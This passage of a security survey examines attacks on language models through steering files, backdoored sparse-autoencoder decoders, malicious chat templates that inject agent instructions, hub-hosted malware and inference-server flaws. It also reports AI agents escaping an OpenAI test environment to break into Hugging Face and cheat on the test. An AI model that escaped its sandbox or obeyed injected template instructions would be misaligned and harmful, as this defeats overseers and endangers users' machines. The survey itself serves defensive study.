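Although the steering files are unsigned, the libraries themselves can be better protected. The Python package for *vLLM-Lens*, one of the eight, comes with published hashes and a signed record of where its release came from. Users can therefore confirm that the library is genuine, but they can still load an unsigned vector into it.

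*vLLM-Lens* also accepts steering vectors in individual requests and applies each one only to the request that included it. This is convenient for researchers, but if an operator exposed the feature to customers, an ordinary user could write to the model's hidden states, at least in their own conversations.

### A safety plugin that promotes brands

To show what a malicious file could do, Yan and colleagues built a plugin that does something useful. It makes a model refuse more harmful requests, which gives people a reason to install it, and it also makes the model recommend a chosen brand. In slightly simplified notation, it changes the hidden state $h$ to

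$$h' = h + \alpha\big[g(h)\,v_{\text{brand}} + (1-g(h))\,v_{\text{refuse}}\big]$$

A small classifier sets $g(h)$ to 1 when the prompt looks like a question about what to buy and to 0 otherwise, so the model receives exactly one of the two vectors.

When plugins added a refusal vector and a brand vector together, the model produced the brand name in 73% to 80% of answers and refused 56% to 68% of harmful requests. With the switch, these figures rose to 91% and 100%. The results appear to come from a single pairing of brand and model.

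Yan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer mentions the brand. Models mention famous brands even without steering, so the success rate means little unless it is compared with the unsteered rate. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Brand | Mentions without the plugin | Mentions with the plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola | 26.7–44.4% | 73.3–97.8% |
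| Pepsi | 33.3–42.2% | 68.9–88.9% |
| Nike | 42.2–60.0% | 73.3–100% |
| Adidas | 31.1–53.3% | 71.1–93.3% |
| Tesla | 20.0–37.8% | 62.2–88.9% |
| Mercedes | 4.4–11.1% | 66.7–95.6% |

The average mention rate across all 30 combinations rose from 33% to 82%. The rate rose in every case, by between 18 points (Adidas on Qwen-2.5-14B) and 87 points (Mercedes on Llama-3.1-8B). However, the "success rate" of 84% for Nike on Qwen-2.5-7B was up from a starting rate of 60%. The percentages are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that each is based on only 45 questions.

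The plugin was also meant to make the model praise the brand and ignore its competitors. With the plugin, between 72% and 96% of the answers that mentioned the brand were positive. This share was often higher than without steering, but some unsteered models were already just as positive. The paper has no figures for how often the model mentioned competitors.

The plugin had the advertised safety benefit. With it, the five models refused 96% to 100% of harmful requests, the same rates as with a plugin that contained only the refusal vector. Mistral-7B improved most, from 16% to 100%. A user who tested the plugin for its stated purpose would probably conclude that it worked very well.

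The plugin might be less impressive in daily use. According to its formula, it applies the refusal vector to every prompt that isn't about shopping, including harmless ones that the model may then refuse. Yan and colleagues measured refusals only on safety-related questions, so it isn't clear how often the model would refuse harmless requests.

The refusal-component filter would backfire here, because it would remove the plugin's refusal vector and leave most of the advertising in place.

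Yan and colleagues propose a different defence, Scrubbing, which is meant to suppress abnormal changes to the hidden states while the model runs. They say in the abstract, introduction and conclusion that it reduces the attack's success by 80%, but they report no experiment to support that figure. The section on the design of the attack and the defence describes only the attack in detail, and the results include no table or graph for Scrubbing.

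The 80% figure is also ambiguous. If it is a relative cut, average mentions would fall from 82% to about 16%, half the rate of the unsteered models, so the defence would also suppress ordinary brand mentions. If it means 80 percentage points, brands would almost disappear from the answers. Either reading makes more sense for Mercedes, which the unsteered models rarely mentioned, but the paper doesn't name the brand or the model. There is no good reason to rely on this defence until someone publishes the data.

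### Backdoored sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that rewrite hidden states as interpretable features, have two parts. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a much longer list of features $f$, and a decoder turns the features back into an approximation of the hidden state:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

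ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild $h$ accurately while keeping most features at zero. To steer the model with the autoencoder, software raises or lowers a feature's value and passes the rebuilt hidden state $\hat h$ to the next layer in place of $h$.

In October 2026, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues showed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that a publisher can plant behaviour by changing only the autoencoder's decoder. They left the model and the encoder unchanged, so a given hidden state still produces the same features. Suppose a feature for computer code is active with strength 2, and its column in the original decoder is $(0, 1, 0)$. It contributes $(0, 2, 0)$ to the rebuilt hidden state. If the attacker changes the column to $(0, 1, 0.5)$, the feature has the same strength and label on the researcher's screen but contributes $(0, 2, 1)$.

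The planted behaviour was harmless, since the model only added a print statement to programs it wrote. Ahlers and colleagues first explicitly instructed the model to do this and collected its answers. They then trained the decoder to produce the same answers without the instruction. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 139 programming tasks held out of training, with an autoencoder at one layer at a time.

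The first experiment used no trigger. The median insertion rate across layers was 92% for Gemma and 88% for the other two models, and the original autoencoders never caused the insertion. Because the behavior doesn't depend on a trigger and anyone who read the code would notice it, it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here.

The second experiment added a trigger, a line at the start of the prompt that gave a particular year. The same line with the previous year was supposed to have no effect. Every column of the table except the last gives medians across all the layers tested. A task counts as "correct for both years" if the model inserted the statement for the trigger year and left it out for the previous year.

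| Model | Inserted for trigger year | Inserted for other year | Correct for both years | Correct for both, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.5% | 5.4% | 9.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.7% | 31.7% | 10.1% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 49.6% | 14.0% | 68.3% |

At most layers, the backdoor either failed to respond to the trigger or responded to the wrong year as well. It was reliable only in Gemma's first ten layers, where the "correct for both" rate was at least 95%. At the next layer, the rate was 8%. An attacker can publish only the files that work, so Gemma's best layers matter more than its median. Still, a user who wants an autoencoder for a later layer would not pick one of these files.

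The standard quality tests did not detect most of the change. Ahlers and colleagues compared the originals with the versions that had no trigger, at three layers in each model. One test measures how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when the rebuilt hidden state replaces the real one. Its score changed by about half a point or less on Gemma and Llama. On Qwen it fell at all three layers, by 16 points in the worst case, which someone who had the original score would notice. The number of active features barely changed, as expected, because the encoder was frozen.

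The attack works only if the rebuilt hidden state goes back into the model, so an autoencoder used just to read features can't affect the output. Steering software could instead add only the change that the user asked for, $W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f)$, where $f$ and $f'$ are the lists of features before and after editing. That term is zero when the user hasn't edited anything, so the planted behaviour would not appear. Ahlers and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. They suggest comparing a downloaded autoencoder's effect on the model's behaviour with that of a trusted one, but haven't tested how well this works.

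### How many people use these files

All three research teams made their own malicious files, and none reports finding one in circulation. The number of potential victims also seems small, since Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe sharing of steering files as "still small" compared with sharing of models. They note, however, that llama.cpp can load a downloaded vector with a single option and that Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several popular models.

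Their main commercial example, a paid steering service from the interpretability company Goodfire, is out of date. Goodfire announced in a February 2026 notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that it has deprecated its autoencoder demo and API. IBM Research's *vLLM Hook*, a newer plugin for steering models on vLLM, had 154 stars on GitHub in August 2026, very few for a tool aimed at companies that serve models.

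Download counts are less consistent. *creative-writing-control-vectors-v2.5.1-EXPERIMENTAL*, by jukofyork, offered vectors that change a model's fiction style, and Hugging Face showed 60 downloads in a month in late 2024. PromptLayer's *creative-writing-control-vectors-v3.0* lists 246,637 downloads for a later version of the same collection, with no source or time period. If that figure is even roughly right, at least one set of vectors has reached many hobbyists, though automated downloads can inflate such counts and a download doesn't prove that anyone used the file.

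Many sparse autoencoders damage the model they are attached to, which also makes attacks through them less practical. Llama 3.1 solved 67.6% of the programming tasks by itself and a median of 20.1% with an unpoisoned autoencoder attached. Few people would run a coding assistant that way, so the more likely victims are researchers, whose experiments a tampered autoencoder could also corrupt.

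## What attackers have put on public model hubs

Researchers made all the malicious adapters, steering files and autoencoders described so far. Attackers have also published harmful files on Hugging Face, but in the cases below they used ordinary malware or hidden text instructions and did not need to alter any weights. They could do this because a downloaded model is a folder of files, some of which are programs.

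### What comes with the weights

A typical repository has a configuration file with the number of layers, the size of the hidden states and other facts that software needs to build the model. Tokenizer files define how to split text into tokens. If the model has an unusual design, the repository may also include its own Python code, and the configuration lists which files the loading software should run. Hugging Face's transformers library runs this code only if the user permits it with the `trust_remote_code` setting.

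Most chat models also come with a chat template, a small program written in the templating language Jinja2. Before every reply, it turns the conversation into a single text for the model to continue, with markers that show who wrote what. The template can contain conditions and insert text of its own.

What else an attacker can put in the weight file depends on its format.

| Format | What it stores | Can loading it run code? | What it can hide |
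|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle (used by older PyTorch files) | Any Python object, including weights | Yes, unless the loader forbids it | Code that runs on loading |
| Safetensors | Weights | Not by design | Data disguised as weights |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and the chat template | Not by design | Instructions in the template, or a whole program after the weights |

Pickle files can run code when loaded, so Hugging Face developed safetensors as a safer format, according to JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. The hub also scans pickle files, but the security company ReversingLabs points out that the scanner checks against a list of dangerous functions, so it can miss ones that aren't listed. Two malicious models the company found in early 2025 had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's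 *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025).

GGUF is the usual format for running models on personal computers. Its header records where the weights start and end, and loaders ignore anything after them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes how an attacker can use this to append a program without affecting the model. The safetensors loader, by contrast, rejects files with extra bytes at the end. EvilModel, a 2021 study, hid malware in the low bits of the weights themselves. This could work in any of these formats, but hidden data does nothing until another program extracts it.

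Safetensors stops code from running when software loads a model's weights, but the weights can still make the model misbehave, so the format does not protect against the backdoors described earlier. It also does not protect against a malicious chat template, because the template is in a separate file.

### Two campaigns that used chat templates

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, working for a small security project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five were malicious, or about 1.5 per million. By the next day they had 2,428 downloads in total. Two accounts had uploaded them, and each used the chat template in a different way.

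The first account, Mir2k, offered two "uncensored" models, one labelled as abliterated. Each file had a Windows trojan appended after the weights. The account uploaded the models on 14 and 16 November and changed their templates on 26 November, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a repost of a Japanese news story. Each new template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If the user ran that command, it extracted the trojan from the model file on their disk and started it. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

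*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news story, makes clear that the user has to run the command to infect the computer, and that chatting with the model does not infect it. The Japanese story is mistaken in saying that loading the new template was enough to run the malware.

The second account, timdedid, uploaded three models whose templates contained a trigger phrase. When the phrase appeared in a user's message, the template added a fake system instruction for an agent with terminal access to download and run a script. The script's effect is unknown.

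The backdoor in the timdedid models is an instruction that the attacker put in the template, outside the weights. Its effect is much like that of the coding-agent backdoors that Syros and colleagues trained into models, but it required no training. It is also easier to find, because anyone who opens the template can read the instruction, and an operator who logs the full text that reaches the model will see it. The instruction won't appear in the user's chat window, and checking the weights alone would miss it.

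Researchers had already tested the method. Düzgün credits the company Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Fogel et al. (2026) with measuring the attack on 18 models and four serving engines.

The Malspark findings lack independent confirmation. The Russian and Japanese stories and a Hong Kong account, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), all rely on Düzgün, and none describes a separate analysis of the files. 黃 reports that Hugging Face had removed all five repositories by 29 November, when downloads had reached 2,807. The removal suggests that Hugging Face took the report seriously, but it doesn't verify the details.

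There were probably far fewer victims than downloads. One person can download a model several times, and some of the later downloads may have come from researchers. Mir2k's templates were also harmless until 26 November, the day of the scan. Anyone who downloaded a model before then and never updated it would have the trojan on disk but would not see the command that starts it.

The count of five covers only GGUF models that were still online, not all the dangerous models on the hub. The security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, as The Next Web (2026) reported in May. The two figures measure different things, and a suspicious file may be harmless, so the number of attacks can't be worked out from either.

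The scan's largest limitation is that it doesn't check the weights. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, inspects the template and looks for hidden bytes without running the model. It can also build a clean copy of a file, but leaves the weights unchanged. A model with a backdoor in its weights would pass the inspection, and the "clean" copy would still contain the backdoor.

### Malware that uses a model as bait

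Other attacks made little use of a model. After OpenAI released a model called Privacy Filter in April 2026, someone published a fake version under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a script from the repository. On Windows, that script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

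The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Nobody knows how many real people ran the script. HiddenLayer also found six earlier repositories from another account with nearly the same script, including one that claimed to offer an uncensored model.

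In November 2026, JFrog, another security company, described an attack that could start when software loaded the model, whereas the fake repository described above depended on persuading people to run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account uploaded a fake version of a small Llama model on 24 November. The repository had the same credential-stealing code in its custom Python files and in two pickle files, and its chat template also tried to run code.

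An up-to-date machine with default settings would have blocked all three routes. Transformers runs custom code only if the user allows it, and it renders templates in a sandbox, which cuts them off from the rest of the machine. PyTorch has blocked code in pickle files by default since version 2.6. However, some serving software renders templates without a sandbox, and users often have to allow custom code to run an unusual model.

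JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the files. The agent stole its own keys by testing the first model on its own machine, then posted them publicly. Five hours later the account uploaded a second model, which had no weights, and the hub gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

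That was two days before the Malspark scan, so these repositories were not among its five. They show that we can learn little from counting malicious models on a single day, because the hub removes the ones it knows about.

In 2024 JFrog flagged roughly 100 models that ran hidden code, but most seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, according to HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024). Criminals have also used Hugging Face to store malware unrelated to language models. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes Android malware that a fake antivirus app downloaded from the hub as an "update".

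### Flaws in the software that loads models

A user who refuses custom code and avoids pickle still depends on the loading software to enforce those choices. In 2026, researchers found several flaws in such software that let a model's publisher override them.

The serving engine SGLang rendered some chat templates without a sandbox, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. If an operator loads a malicious GGUF model, the model's chat template can run any Python code on the server when someone sends a request to the reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance. CERT/CC had received neither a patch nor a reply from SGLang's maintainers when it last updated its notice on the flaw, CVE-2026-5760, on 27 April 2026. The Hacker News notes that developers had already fixed the same kind of flaw in two other packages, llama_cpp_python and vLLM.

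The vLLM flaw from 2026, CVE-2026-41523, affects fewer people. vLLM checked part of a model's configuration with an `assert`, which Python skips in optimised mode, so a malicious model could run code on a server in that mode. According to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, version 0.22.0 fixes this.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, checked whether the user had allowed custom code, but at a different point from where it loaded the code, so a repository could get code past the check. In one flaw, the check missed a file that the loader would later run. In another, the repository could change during the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the download. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0, on 1 May 2026, by moving the check to the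 point where the code loads. Hugging Face also acknowledged a similar flaw that researchers reported in transformers.

A file can also be used to attack its loader without a template or custom code. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes a bug in llama.cpp, since fixed, in which a malformed GGUF file could make the program read and write outside the memory set aside for it. So a format marked "not by design" in the table of formats may still be open to attack through bugs in its loader.

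None of these notices reports an attack that used the flaw. The template in JFrog's case shows that at least one attacker was trying the same general approach as the SGLang exploit. The consequences go beyond stolen passwords, because someone who can run code on an inference server may be able to change the weights, hidden states and cache of the models it runs. The publisher of a file would then have the powers of an intruder on the server. (Flaws that an attacker can reach over the network, without getting anyone to load a model, can lead to the same result.)

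### Did the July 2026 intrusion change any models?

An attacker who controlled the hub itself could reach even people who download only from publishers they trust. AI agents came close to that position in a campaign that lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing their ability to find and exploit software flaws when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions.

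In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are hosted applications) and said it had verified its published software. The disclosure came only three days after the intrusion ended, while the company was still assessing the effect on customer data.

A longer technical report followed on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents gained permission to change source code and opened a pull request (a proposed change) to probe the company's automated build system. The review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to build processes, and the published packages matched their expected hashes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns against treating these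 findings as proof that the agents had no write access.

HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), an outside analysis, examined 510 files that the agents had stored in two public repositories. The files included evidence of a change to a container image (a packaged copy of software ready to run), but the analysts couldn't determine the purpose of the change. They don't identify the image as one that Hugging Face published, so the finding doesn't contradict the company's account. The files covered less than nine hours of the campaign, and many were encrypted.

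The evidence suggests that the agents did not alter any hosted model, but nearly all of it comes from Hugging Face's own investigation. They did add files to the hub, including a malicious dataset they used to break in. One of the flaws they exploited was a template injection, the same general type as SGLang's.

If this kind of access allowed overwriting stored models, an intruder with other aims could replace Meta's Llama with a backdoored copy, and users would download it from Meta's own page. The intruder would not need to persuade them to download an adapter. To check the file, users would need a hash from an older copy or another source. Access to source code could be worse, because a malicious change to a library such as transformers would run on the machines of people who installed it, whichever model they used.

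### Why the attacks found so far leave the weights alone

None of these attackers needed to plant behaviour in a model's weights, and researchers created all the weight backdoors described earlier. There are two explanations, and both are probably partly right.

Weight backdoors may be rare because attackers have easier options. A password stealer works as soon as someone runs it, while a backdoored model is useful to an attacker only if the victim deploys it, gives it access to something valuable and then uses it on an input that contains the trigger. The timdedid template gives attackers a way to control an agent without a training run. The cost of training alone is unlikely to deter them, as ProjectDiscovery's cheap coding backdoor suggests, but a template is simpler to write and doesn't risk damaging the model's other abilities.

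The other explanation is that people aren't finding the backdoors that exist. According to JFrog, the hub automatically scans for malware, dangerous pickle code and exposed secrets, but none of these scans tests how a model behaves. They can miss even ordinary malware. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that in March 2026 every scanner on the site failed to flag a fake model that gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine, even though the malicious code was in plain text. A backdoor in the weights has no readable code, so detecting one usually requires running the model or comparing it with a trusted original.

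Victims are also less likely to notice a weight backdoor than malware, which leaves unfamiliar programs and network connections that an analyst can trace. If a model recommends a product too often or writes insecure code, people may assume it is an ordinary mistake and never report it.

The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that weight backdoors are rare. A stronger reason to think they are rare is that attackers can still get what they want with a script or a template. That could change if hubs start checking both thoroughly, which would give attackers more reason to hide malicious behaviour in the weights.

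## Taking control of the inference server

An intruder who takes control of an inference server can change the model it runs, even if the company checked every model file it downloaded. The intruder doesn't have to persuade anyone to install anything. Serving engines include functions for changing a model while it runs, because operators need them for ordinary work.

### The parts of a serving engine

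Engines such as vLLM and SGLang divide the work among several programs. The table gives a simplified layout.

| Part | What it does | What someone who controls it could change |
|---|---|---|
| API front end | Receives requests, checks keys, turns text into tokens and returns replies | Prompts and replies |
| Scheduler | Groups requests so that the GPU can process many at once, and keeps track of the KV cache | Which requests run, and which cache entries they use |
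| Workers | Hold the weights in GPU memory and compute the hidden states | Weights, adapters, hidden states, KV cache and token scores |

These programs exchange messages constantly. When they all run on one machine, the messages can stay inside it. A model too large for one machine needs workers on several, so the messages cross a network. If a program accepts messages without checking the sender, anyone who can reach it can send it malicious ones.

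### Interfaces that write to a running model

An inference engine can serve many customers from one copy of a base model by keeping the large base weights in memory and applying a different small adapter to each request. Operators can add or remove adapters without a restart.

Updating the weights of a running model is most useful in reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a training program adjusts the weights according to how good the answers were, and the cycle repeats. Restarting the inference engine after every adjustment would be slow, so the training program sends the new weights while the engine is running.

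Some engines also accept embeddings, the vectors that normally come from the model's embedding table, in place of text. An application can send an image that another program has already encoded, or trained vectors that match no word. The caller directly sets the first hidden states of their own request, which a customer limited to text cannot do. A serious flaw in vLLM's version of this interface, CVE-2025-62164, meant that a malformed embedding could make the server write outside the memory set aside for the embedding.

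Hooks are functions that run when a layer finishes its computation, and they can read or replace its output. Researchers use them to study and steer models.

Someone who reaches these functions without permission has write access even if the code has no bugs. For example, a caller who can tell an engine to load new weights can have it load backdoored ones. Operators therefore have to control who can call the functions as well as fix bugs in them.

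### Six flaws in SGLang

On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC published a notice on six flaws in SGLang.

| Flaw | Where it lies | Condition | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-15969 | Loading an adapter from tensors (arrays of numbers sent in the request) | No login needed | Run code |
| CVE-2026-15976 | Updating weights from disk | The server loads weights from a Hugging Face repository | Run code |
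| CVE-2026-15971 | An optional "dumper" component | The operator has enabled it | Run code |
| CVE-2026-15974 | Image input to the chat interface | The server accepts images | Read local files and reach internal services |
| CVE-2026-15977 | A page of information about the server | The operator has set only an administrator key | Obtain API keys |
| CVE-2026-15978 | Sending weights to other machines | The operator has set no keys | Copy all the weights |

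The flaws in the adapter and weight-update functions both come from pickle. The adapter function blocks dangerous objects using an incomplete list, and the weight-update function can fall back on an unsafe way of reading some files. The leaked API keys may be just as useful to someone who wants to change the model, because if they include the administrator's, an intruder could call the weight-update function exactly as the operator does.

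When CERT/CC published the notice, no patch existed and its attempts to coordinate with the maintainers had failed. CERT/CC said the maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, a format that stores only data, but pickle was still the default for internal messages. In the meantime, it advised operators to keep the service off untrusted networks and disable functions they don't use.

It is unclear whether a complete fix exists. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the weight-update flaw in versions up to and including 0.5.15. A later version may fix it, or 0.5.15 may just have been the newest version at the time. Wiz's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026) lists a fix as available, but Wiz, a security company, generated the page with AI. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026) records no exploitation of the adapter flaw as of 31 July, only one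 day after the notice.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025) describes an earlier, similar flaw in the SGLang function that updates weights from tensors. When the flaw was published in September 2025, an exploit was already public and the maintainers had not replied to the person who reported it. GCVE's *GHSA-9W53-XR52-MWGJ* (2025) lists versions up to 0.5.3 as affected.

### ShadowMQ

Some inference engines misuse pickle in the same way when their parts exchange messages. In November 2025 Oligo Security described ShadowMQ, a flaw it had found in six projects. Each project received messages over a network through ZeroMQ, a common messaging library, and unpacked them with pickle without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the connection could send a message that ran code on the server.

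Oligo first noticed the problem in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models. It then found nearly identical code in other projects, because developers had copied files between them. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with a comment that credits vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both for its Max Server.

Oligo and The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) describe the situation as of November 2025.

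| Project | Flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine the default, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message, version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, June 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None assigned | No fix |
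| SGLang | None assigned | Incomplete fixes |

Meta fixed the flaw in version 0.0.41, about two weeks after Oligo reported it, according to The Hacker News' *Meta's Llama Framework Flaw Exposes AI Systems to Remote Code Execution Risks* (2025). Oligo describes the vLLM flaw as fixed, but The Hacker News points out that the old engine still contains it, so an operator who kept using that engine would remain exposed.

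Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. Oligo doesn't say how many of these connections used pickle, and ZeroMQ has many other uses, so the number of vulnerable servers could be much smaller.

The same pattern appeared in SGLang in 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-7301* (2026) describes a scheduler for image and video generation that accepted connections from any network by default and unpacked the messages with pickle. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability*, published the same day, 18 May, says that all three flaws require this generation mode. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-537* (2026) describes another case, in a module that splits work between machines, which affected every version before 0.5.10.

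### Flaws in vLLM, Triton and NemoClaw

An attacker can also exploit a server through its ordinary public interface. CVE-2026-22778 affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixes it. The attack combines two bugs. The first, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), is an error message that reveals an address in the server's memory, which cuts the guesses needed to find the right location from 4 billion to about eight. The second is in software that decodes video. Together they could let an attacker run code on the server, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the vulnerability as critical because the attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user. According to GitLab, servers without a video model are not affected.

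Keys and passwords help only if the front end enforces them. vLLM's front end relies on Starlette, a Python library for web services. *BadHost, il bug "da un carattere" che espone migliaia di server LLM* (Bai, 2026) reports that auditors of vLLM's code found that a malformed request could get past some access checks in programs built on Starlette. The flaw, CVE-2026-48710, affects checks that use the request's path to decide what a caller may do. Outsiders may therefore have been able to reach administrative functions that an operator protected with such a check. Starlette 1.0.1 fixed the flaw on 21 May 2026.

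A flaw in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, involved writing more directly. Triton lets users put data in memory shared with the server, which is faster than sending it. Jackson (2025), in *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*, explains that Triton did not check whether the memory a user asked for was the server's own. Wiz, which found the flaw, said the possible consequences included manipulation of the model's responses and theft of models and data. Version 25.07 fixed the flaw in August 2025.

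An attacker might also reach a model on someone's own computer. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, CVE-2026-65105, that could let a malicious web page take over the local model service and plant lasting hidden instructions in the chat template. These instructions would affect every conversation without changing the model's weights. Oasis Security disclosed the flaw in August 2026, when there were no reports of real attacks.

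### What running code on the server would allow

An intruder who can run code inside a worker can change the model's weights as easily as read them, because they are arrays of numbers in the worker's memory. The intruder could edit a few weights, replace one customer's adapter with another, add a steering vector at some layer or alter entries in the KV cache.

None of this would change the files on disk. An engine normally reads the weights from disk when it starts and then works from the copy in memory. An operator who hashed the files every hour would get the expected hash every time, even if the model in memory had a backdoor. Restarting the engine would remove the change by reloading the clean weights, unless the intruder had also altered something that runs at startup.

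An attacker who can run code on an inference server could also change the model's activations and weights. This is an inference from the access that code execution gives, and the published reports on intrusions at AI companies don't describe anyone doing it. The inference is fairly safe, though, because steering plugins and weight-update functions already make the same kinds of change for legitimate reasons.

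An intruder faces practical obstacles. Code that runs only in the front end can rewrite prompts and replies, but it can't change the weights unless it can also reach a worker or call a function that writes to one. When an engine splits a large model across several GPUs, each worker holds only part of each weight matrix, so an edit may require coordinated changes on every worker. A large service also runs many copies of a model. If it spreads requests evenly over 20 servers and an intruder alters one, about 5% of requests will reach the altered copy. This limits the damage but also makes the misbehaviour hard to reproduce, because a customer who gets a strange answer and repeats the request will probably get a normal one.

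### What intruders have done

The documented case closest to this scenario happened on 8 November 2026. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang and ran code on one of the company's inference servers. NEAR AI sells private access to models, which it runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware designed to keep data hidden even from the company. SGLang was running inside that environment, so the attacker could have read requests as the server processed them, including confidential ones.

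The attacker then moved to other systems, where they downloaded account details for about 100 users and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. The agents were on an older system outside the protected environment. Two customers' API keys also appeared in exposed logs.

NEAR AI doesn't mention any change to a model, or say whether it looked for one. Its report came out the day after the attack and refers to both a completed forensic review and an "investigation to date", so its findings may not be final. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) adds that the company hasn't identified the flaw by number or named the affected versions, so it's unclear whether the attack used one of the flaws in the CERT/CC notices.

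Fireworks, which hosts open models for other companies, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a financially motivated criminal group stole billing information and secrets such as access keys in the first breach. In the second, attackers got in through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines and ran their own workload there.

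*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the material stolen from Fireworks AI included dataset fragments and unfinished model weights, but that the company found no sign that anyone had obtained prompts or replies from its inference service. Someone who can run programs on machines that hold unfinished models might be able to alter the models before they go into use. The accounts of the breach describe access to the weights and theft, but do not mention any changes to the weights.

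The company at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, but later added both to its account of what was accessed, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Other companies' early assurances also deserve caution.

Most intruders on AI systems seem to want access they can sell. In LLMjacking, criminals use stolen keys to run models at someone else's expense or resell the access. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz counted 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that had security incidents between October and early November. Wiz tracked keys stolen from two of these platforms' customers. Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the theft. One was then used for 14 to 120 calls a day until the fourth day, when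 it was used for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The other was used for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, a week after the theft. At list prices, the two cases together cost more than $100,000.

Greig cites larger losses seen by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant, with some organisations charged more than $100,000 in a single day and as much as $1 million in total. Many of these attacks don't involve taking over an inference server, because the attacker needs only a valid key.

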